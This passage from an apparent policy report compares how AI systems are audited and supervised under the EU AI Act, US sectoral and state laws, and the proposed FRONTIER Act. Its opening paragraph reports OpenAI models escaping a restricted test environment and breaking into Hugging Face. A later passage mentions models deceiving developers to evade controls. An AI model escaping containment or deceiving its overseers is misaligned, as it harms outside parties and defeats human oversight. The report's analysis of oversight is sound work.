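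Supervision after release can also start too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the AI Office could act, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

The case for supervision is strongest for planned changes to a system that somebody has already examined. Relying on supervision alone is also reasonable when mistakes quickly become visible and are easy to reverse, as with a tool that assigns students to the wrong course level. A missed cancer is neither quickly visible nor easy to reverse. A biased rejection may be reversible, but only if someone discovers it, which usually requires an inspector with time to analyse the data.

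### How ready the authorities are

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine had named both a notifying and a market surveillance authority in June 2026, while another twelve, including Germany, had only proposals, announcements or one of the two authorities. Germany's law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year late, and made the national network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the main market surveillance authority (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The regulator covers certain AI systems in worker management, education and critical infrastructure, while the financial supervisor remains responsible for the financial sector.

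Counts of these authorities differ widely. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. A Commission version of the list with eight entries marks three (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision. In September, the ADAPT Centre recorded 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries, including some that were not yet on the Commission's lists. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS gives a far higher number and says that member states did notify their authorities. That total probably includes many existing product-safety offices and sector regulators, so it is weak evidence of how many have anyone who can examine an AI model.

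About two-thirds of the countries in the ADAPT Centre's survey divide the work among existing regulators. Ireland, for example, uses 15 bodies, while Cyprus gives all of it to its communications commissioner. A medicines agency knows how hospitals work, which helps it judge a diagnostic tool. But 15 bodies need either 15 groups of AI specialists or a central team they can share. Germany has chosen to set up a shared team at the Bundesnetzagentur.

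Figures on staff are scarce. The German bill, published by the Bundestag, estimated that the federal cybersecurity office, one of several German agencies involved, would need 13 new posts for its tasks under the law, at about €1.5 million a year in salaries and €1 million in other costs. At EU level, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July, days before the AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models. By the autumn, about 40 people worked in the Office's AI safety unit, according to the report that Uuk summarised. The Digital Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's annual budget.

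The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to name an authority. A lawsuit could lead the state to name one, but it wouldn't provide trained inspectors by December 2027. Until a country has trained inspectors, the main check on hiring software there will be the provider's own signed assessment.

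## US rules for AI in medicine, vehicles, hiring and chatbots

In the United States, the rules for an AI system depend on the product it is part of or the decision it helps to make, and often on the state. There is no equivalent of Annex III. A company that sells a scan reader, a driver-assistance system and a hiring tool must follow three separate sets of rules, and only the scan reader needs a federal authority's approval before sale.

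The table compares six arrangements. NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and the FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration.

| Product or use | Writes the requirement | Assesses the system | Permits or stops release | Punishes breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device | Congress and the FDA | FDA, using the maker's evidence | FDA | FDA and courts |
| Car | Congress and NHTSA | Manufacturer | No federal permission needed; NHTSA can order a recall | NHTSA and courts |
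| Airliner | Congress and the FAA | FAA, largely through the manufacturer's employees | FAA | FAA and courts |
| Hiring tool, New York City | City Council and a city department | Auditor hired by the employer or vendor | No permission needed, but use without a recent audit is unlawful | City department |
| Automated decisions, Colorado from 2027 | State legislature | No outside assessor | No permission needed | State attorney general |
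| Companion chatbot, California | State legislature | No outside assessor | No permission needed | Mainly injured users, through the courts |

### Medical devices

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices reach the market by one of three routes. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* counted how many entries on the agency's list of AI devices had come through each route by 5 September 2026.

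| Route | What the maker must show | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market | 1,553 |
| De Novo classification | No comparable device exists, but controls can keep the low or moderate risk acceptable | 40 |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is reasonably safe and effective, usually on evidence from clinical trials | 21 |

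The total of 1,614 was up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The share of 510(k) clearances has hardly changed. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* also put it at 96% for an earlier list of 1,247 devices.

The De Novo route accounts for only 40 entries, but a device authorised that way can become the comparison for later ones. In 2018 the FDA used this route to authorise IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. In the maker's test on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. Two years later the FDA cleared a competing product, EyeArt, by comparing it with IDx-DR.

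This saves the second company from having to justify a new type of device. It also means that a weakness in the first authorisation can carry over to later products unless a reviewer looks beyond the comparison.

The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* is an imperfect record of the devices the agency has reviewed, because it depends partly on what makers put in their public summaries and leaves out a device until a later update if its summary isn't published in time. The Medical Futurist states that no authorised device used generative AI as of September 2026. The list can't fully confirm this, because in 2025 the FDA was still looking for a way to identify devices based on large language models.

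The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 statute, exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions from FDA review. To be exempt, a program must work from medical information without analysing medical images or similar signals. It must also support a professional's judgement and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline behind the suggestion can qualify. Software that marks suspicious spots on chest scans does not qualify, even if a radiologist checks every result, because it analyses images.

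Administrative software and low-risk wellness products also fall outside review. A general-purpose chatbot that people ask about their symptoms generally does too, provided its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis. As under the AI Act, the company influences how its product is classified by how it describes it.

### Cars

Under a 1966 statute, NHTSA writes safety standards covering areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and car manufacturers certify with a label that their own vehicles meet them. NHTSA does not approve models before sale, but it buys and tests some cars afterwards. In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it.

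Self-certification works best where a standard contains a measurable test, such as one for stopping distance. No federal safety standard has set out how well automated driving software must drive, so the certification label on a car with such software is little evidence of how well its AI works. The main federal control is NHTSA's power over defects, which covers any unreasonable safety risk, even in a car that meets every standard.

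Tesla's Autopilot shows how slowly that power can work. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which cars using the driver-assistance system had hit stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with stronger warnings to inattentive drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of the system. It then opened a second investigation into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued.

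NHTSA has had better access to evidence since 2021, when it began requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. But these reports arrive only after a crash, and they don't show how a system compares with human drivers without data on miles driven in similar conditions.

States can require permits where federal law doesn't. California requires one to test or deploy driverless cars on public roads. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, citing safety and misleading information from the company. Cruise had far fewer cars than Tesla, so the speed of the two cases isn't directly comparable. But a regulator that can suspend a permit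 doesn't first have to establish a defect and negotiate a repair.

### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner needs a certificate from the FAA before it can enter service, but the law lets the agency delegate much of the assessment. Under Organization Designation Authorization, selected employees on the manufacturer's payroll check designs and test results against the FAA's rules on the agency's behalf. The FAA decides which findings to delegate and can take them back.

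The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Its certification is the best-documented failure of this kind of delegation, although MCAS wasn't AI. MCAS acted on a reading from a single sensor. False readings contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. During development, Boeing had made the software more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but the certification documents didn't present the changed system as a whole. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated roles.

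The House of Representatives' transportation committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA in its final report of September 2020. The committee said that Boeing staff discussed in 2013 describing MCAS to outsiders as an extension of an existing function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents in such roles perceived undue pressure.

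A separate committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical of delegation and recommended keeping it, partly because American aviation has a strong safety record and manufacturers employ many of the people who understand a new design. The inquiries show that the FAA couldn't choose sensibly what to delegate when it didn't know what had changed. They don't prove that FAA engineers would have caught the fault if they had done all the work themselves.

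Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees at large manufacturers who act on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with their work. Before delegating the assessment of a critical design feature, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. An AI regulator with few specialists would also be tempted to delegate, and a model that changes between assessment and release would create the same problem as MCAS.

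### New York City's bias audits

Hiring software has no federal body with even the FAA's limited role. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

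The audit must compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races or gives them high scores. Its main figure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. In the earlier example, the software shortlists 24% of men and 16% of women, so the ratio for women is 16/24, or about 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination that deserves a closer look.

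The city thus specifies which measure to use, which the AI Act does not, but it sets no limit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The employer could publish the 0.67 and keep using the software.

Auditors don't need the city's approval. They may not work for the employer or the vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool, but either company can still choose and pay them. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect beyond the required figures, or how to interpret that evidence.

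*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested what a job seeker could find a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked employers for corrections.

| What they looked for | Employers, out of 391 |
|---|---|
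| Published bias audit | 18 |
| Notice to candidates | 13 |
| Both | 11 |

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law, since an employer may use no such tool or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. The city's definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their decision-making. Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

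Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but this is weak evidence that the tools were fair. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fell below that threshold and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have a reason to keep a poor ratio private, because it could help a rejected applicant sue. The sample also came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it is weaker evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

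*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in a larger collection. It identified 116 public audits by November 2024, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, erasing the earlier record. Many audits were missing demographic data, and such gaps can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If it also rejected 20 women who hadn't stated their sex, the true rate for women is 42 out of 120, and the ratio falls to 0.70.

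In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

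The comptroller found 17 potential breaches, and the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That reply isn't reassuring, because the department relied on complaints and lost most of the test calls. The comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

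Wright and colleagues showed that outsiders couldn't tell which employers had to publish an audit, so the public had little basis for scrutiny. The comptroller showed that the authority missed apparent faults even in the audits that employers did publish. Neither study measured whether the law had reduced discrimination.

The department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, write that the department declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints or to fully investigate the 17 potential breaches. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to inventory their hiring tools, says the department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a research division. Fines run up to $1,500 per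 violation per day, so active enforcement could make the law expensive to ignore.

### Colorado's retreat from a high-risk regime

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to the EU's approach. It covered "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers would also have had to assess each system's impact themselves every year.

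The original law never took effect. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged it in court, and on 24 April the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Three days later a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' joint request, LawFuel reports. The legislature passed a replacement by large majorities, and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the original with reservations, signed the new law on 14 May.

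Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

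Companies must still tell people when automated technology will be used in an important decision about them. According to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*, if the decision goes against the person, the company must explain it, say how to get more information about the data behind it, and offer human review on request. This could help an applicant whose degree the software misread, but it does less about the gap between 24% and 16%, which no single explanation would reveal.

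Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and it requires them to notify employees, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The state has postponed its detailed rules on the notice. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027. It will not require a bias audit, but a court may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a discrimination case.

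### California's rules on automated decisions

California has two sets of rules, written by different agencies. One set, from its Civil Rights Council, took effect on 1 October 2025 and clarifies that employment discrimination law covers automated systems. Employers must keep data from those systems for four years, and courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias. Failing to test could weaken the employer's defence, though it isn't itself a breach.

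The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations impose more procedural requirements. They apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law that use automated technology for significant decisions on lending, housing, education, employment or health care. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in many cases let people opt out. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out for hiring if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A business can also offer an appeal to a qualified human instead of an opt-out.

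The same regulations require businesses to assess the privacy risks of such uses. The requirement took effect in January 2026 for new activities, and businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess older ones that continue. From April 2028, they must report to the agency on their assessments, but they need no approval to proceed.

The privacy rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a recruiter understands the ranking, considers other information and has authority to depart from it. Under the AI Act, the ranking software would still be high-risk despite the recruiter's involvement. Colorado's test, whether the technology "materially influences" the decision, is closer to the EU's and would probably cover the ranking too. A company can therefore sell one product under four legal definitions, and under two of them, whether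 the rules apply depends partly on how its customers use the product.

### Companion chatbots

In all these cases, lawmakers left the choice of technical controls mostly to agencies or companies. California's legislature was more direct in SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and some video game characters and voice assistants.

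The statute itself contains the guardrails:

- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose clearly that it is AI.
- The operator must have a protocol, published on its website, to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human.
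- The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a known minor or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

No authority examines a chatbot against this list before release. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement. A user injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

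Writing the guardrail into the statute makes some duties easy to check. Anyone with a test account registered to a minor can see whether the reminder appears after three hours. Nobody had to wait for a technical standard, and the operator has no discretion over the interval. But a teenager who talks to the chatbot for two hours every night may never see the reminder. The legislature had little evidence that three hours was the right interval, and changing it requires another statute.

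The duty on suicidal content is harder to check. The law requires a protocol but does not set how many dangerous conversations it must catch, so the operator again decides how well its control has to work. The duties towards minors also depend on what the operator knows, which gives it a reason not to check users' ages closely.

Lawsuits may fill some of these gaps, since a court can order an operator to hand over its tests and messages. But a person can sue only after being injured, and must connect the injury to a violation. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report their number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. A low number could mean that few users were in danger or that the chatbot failed to recognise those who were, and the office can't determine which from the count alone.

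## Outside auditors and licensed verifiers for frontier developers

SB 53, California's law for frontier developers, requires a developer to write and publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and to follow it. Almost nothing in it is as concrete as the state's chatbot law, which specifies what reminder a minor must see and how often. New York has passed a similar law to SB 53. Illinois has added an outside auditor, and a bill in Congress would add a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the developer's plan is good enough.

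### Publishing a safety framework and keeping to it

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These "large frontier developers" must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use, how they secure a model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they decide whether to release it. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for instance if the model helped someone make a biological weapon. A model that gives bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, falls outside this definition.

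Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Stolen weights or a loss of control over a model count as critical safety incidents only if someone is injured or dies, although a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count even if no one is injured.

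New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Fines for later violations can reach $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

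California's maximum fine is also $1 million per violation, and a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation. That fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. For the larger company, the fine itself will hardly influence a decision about a major release, though bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

Neither state requires an outsider to check whether a company follows its framework, so the attorney general has to learn of a breach from an incident report, a journalist or an employee. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which may matter more than the fine.

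### What an auditor can certify when the company wrote the standard

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Auditors will check each developer largely against the framework it wrote itself, so how much they can establish depends on how that framework is worded, as these invented commitments show.

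| Commitment in the framework | What an auditor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Test every new model for help with biological weapons before release | Whether the tests took place before the release date | Whether the tests were hard enough |
| Delay release if the model lets more than 20% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task | Whether the measured share was below 20% | Whether 20% is an acceptable limit |
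| Apply appropriate safeguards | Whether somebody decided that the safeguards were appropriate | Nearly everything else |

Compliance audits could lead companies to write vaguer frameworks, because an auditor can find breaches of precise promises but will almost always pass a company that promises "appropriate safeguards." Under SB 53, a developer can also change its framework without anyone's consent, though it must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days. A company about to exceed its 20% limit could therefore raise the limit first.

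Checking compliance is still useful, because companies under commercial pressure skip steps and outsiders rarely find out. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, The New York Times reported on company emails showing that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. An auditor with access to those emails could have compared them with the company's framework and reported any breach without having to settle how dangerous the model was.

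### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The proposals in Congress go further and would have an outsider judge the framework itself. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes it as a dramatic expansion of the Illinois audit requirement, with audits twice a year. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, CAISI would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one. The IVO would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

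The draft would also have broadly preempted state law, which drew much of the criticism. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the preemption but would still displace the closest state equivalents, including SB 53. The House sent it to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in one of them, Energy and Commerce.

The bill moves licensing authority from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. It contains nothing comparable to the draft's $100 million a year. It also sorts developers into tiers by model size and by their finances over the previous 36 months.

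| Tier | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Annual audit of compliance with its own framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

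Only a handful of companies would be in the top tier. One supporter, quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, argues that tying duties to spending on this scale spares smaller companies needless paperwork. But the top two tiers require both high revenue and high spending, so a start-up that has spent $12 billion on development and sold nothing would face no outside check.

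The 10²⁶ threshold has a similar weakness, because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out that better algorithms could let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing power and so fall outside the regime. King would let the Under Secretary move the threshold in either direction, or cover any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous capabilities.

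### How a licensed verifier would work

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision.

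A very large developer would then hire one of the licensed IVOs and would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow confidentiality and security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The annual compliance auditor would have a weaker position because, although it too would see unredacted material, the developer could forbid it to copy documents or take notes.

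The IVO would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. This would prevent a company from hiding a bad result, such as a finding that its safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak. Some employers in New York City apparently hid bad results from bias audits.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 March | The developer describes to the IVO what it has done or will do |
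| 22 March | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| 31 March | The developer sends the main findings and this opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted report |

If the IVO later learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether another IVO got the same result.

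A developer that refused access or withheld a report would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. But the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives imposes no general duty to carry out an IVO's recommendations. The developer must explain what it intends to do, and the IVO may call that inadequate. The Under Secretary must make rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might bind developers. Without them, a developer could say it will do nothing, publish the IVO's criticism and continue as before, unless the risk was imminent.

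An IVO would lose its licence if its plan was misleading, it seriously departed from the plan, it lost its independence, its methods became obsolete or it broke its other duties. It would also lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This gives an IVO a good reason to report faults, but it may also lead to very long lists of recommendations, since any omission could later put the IVO out of business.

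Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO would begin one year after the first licensed IVO had capacity to take clients. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin. A shortage of IVOs would therefore delay the check instead of the product, whereas in the EU a shortage of notified bodies could keep a product off the market.

### The idea of regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the underlying idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their model, a government decides the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The government supervises a few regulators instead of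 every company.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make three main claims for this approach, one of which is that it would draw on knowledge the government lacks. King expects former engineers from AI companies, insurance experts and staff of government AI safety institutes to set up IVOs. Such talent is scarce in government, as the size of the EU's AI Office shows. But an engineer who has just left a developer may still own its shares, so the people best qualified to judge a company may have to sell their holdings first. The bill leaves the detailed rules on such conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

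A stronger argument for IVOs is that they could act faster. An IVO could adopt a better test within weeks if its approved plan allowed that. California's legislature would have to pass a new statute to change its three-hour reminder, and the EU's technical standards are already late.

The remaining claim is that competition will improve the tests. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, praises the bill for creating a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition would improve the tests if developers wanted the most accurate verifier. King writes that the threat of losing a licence would keep the work rigorous, and that no developer wants an IVO that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. Those preferences are plausible, but they don't include strictness. A developer with a weak safety programme might well pay extra for a less thorough IVO.

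The bill also departs from the original model in the outcome it targets. A government can measure accident rates and use them to compare private regulators. The FRONTIER Act's standard is instead "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that an AI model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk after considering how likely and how large each is.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible incident would cost $10 trillion. An IVO that puts the probability of this incident at 1 in 1,000 calculates an expected loss of $10 billion and finds the model acceptable. Another IVO could run the same tests, put the probability at 1 in 100, and find the model unacceptable because the expected loss is $100 billion. No record of past incidents shows which estimate is right, and safety engineers have no particular qualification to estimate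 the benefits. The people who would bear the loss may also receive little of the $50 billion, and the definition doesn't account for how benefits and losses are distributed.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

A developer could shop around among licensed IVOs for a lenient one, as an EU provider can among notified bodies. The developer also pays the IVO, so an IVO that offends its client risks losing the contract. With only a handful of potential clients, that contract could be most of the IVO's income.

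The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the result. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs remained independent, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. These rules would stop crude arrangements such as a bonus for a favourable report, but an IVO would still have a reason to please a client if it hoped to have its contract renewed.

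Supporters can reply that an IVO has more to lose from one revoked licence than from one lost client. That argument holds only if the Under Secretary would be willing to revoke a licence. If there were only two or three IVOs, removing one might leave developers without a verifier. Regulators have faced a similar problem in accounting, where the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four large firms to audit most big American companies. They have since had to consider whether they can risk losing another.

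The bill also shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the rules couldn't be guilty of it. The bill protects IVOs because few insurers would cover a small firm against a billion-dollar claim. But this protection removes one of the main reasons for private assessors to be careful, and leaves the licence as almost the only check on their work. Notified bodies in the EU, by contrast, must carry liability insurance.

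The FRONTIER Act also drops the draft's protection against retaliation for employees, who often know about problems that no document records. An engineer who told the government about an incident could therefore be risking their job. The bill does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident in confidence. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, therefore slightly overstates the gap when it objects that whistleblowers have no way to report violations of the new regime.

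### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether client payment distorts audits comes from audits of industrial pollution in India. In Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with that regulator on an experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

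They randomly divided 473 plants in and around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, into two groups. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned the auditor at random, so the plant couldn't choose.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Engineers revisited some plants without warning and repeated the auditor's measurements.
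- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended partly on how close its readings were to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers measured 59% above it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors invented or adjusted them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The difference also appeared among auditors who worked under both systems during the same period, so it can't be due simply to more honest people joining the new system.

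The plants with reformed audits also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. This matters for AI because an accurate report has little value if nobody acts on it. The plants knew that the regulator in Gujarat could impose heavy sanctions on extreme polluters.

The experiment doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have achieved much less. Gujarat also had many auditors and many plants, while American frontier regulation would involve few auditors and few developers. Random assignment would make little difference if only two IVOs had the expertise to test a given model, and each new assignment would expose a developer's secrets to another set of people.

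The biggest difference is that the engineers could put a probe into the same chimney and compare their reading with the auditor's, while nobody has a comparable measurement of a frontier model's catastrophic risk. The Gujarat results therefore apply best to compliance audits, which check facts such as whether a test took place and what score the model got, and less well to an IVO's verdict that a framework is adequate. Still, an auditor who skews a simple measurement to please a client seems unlikely to be stricter on a question of judgement.

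The FRONTIER Act includes one element of the Gujarat scheme. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment, which could serve as a repeat measurement if it were ordered at random and not only after something had gone wrong. The bill still has developers choose and pay their own IVOs, but changing that would not be very hard. The bill already lets the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of registration, and a similar fee could finance a common fund for assessments. The Under Secretary could then choose among the qualified IVOs. This would give up some of the competition that supporters want, but IVOs would no longer compete for developers' business by being lenient.

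### What METR could and couldn't establish about Anthropic

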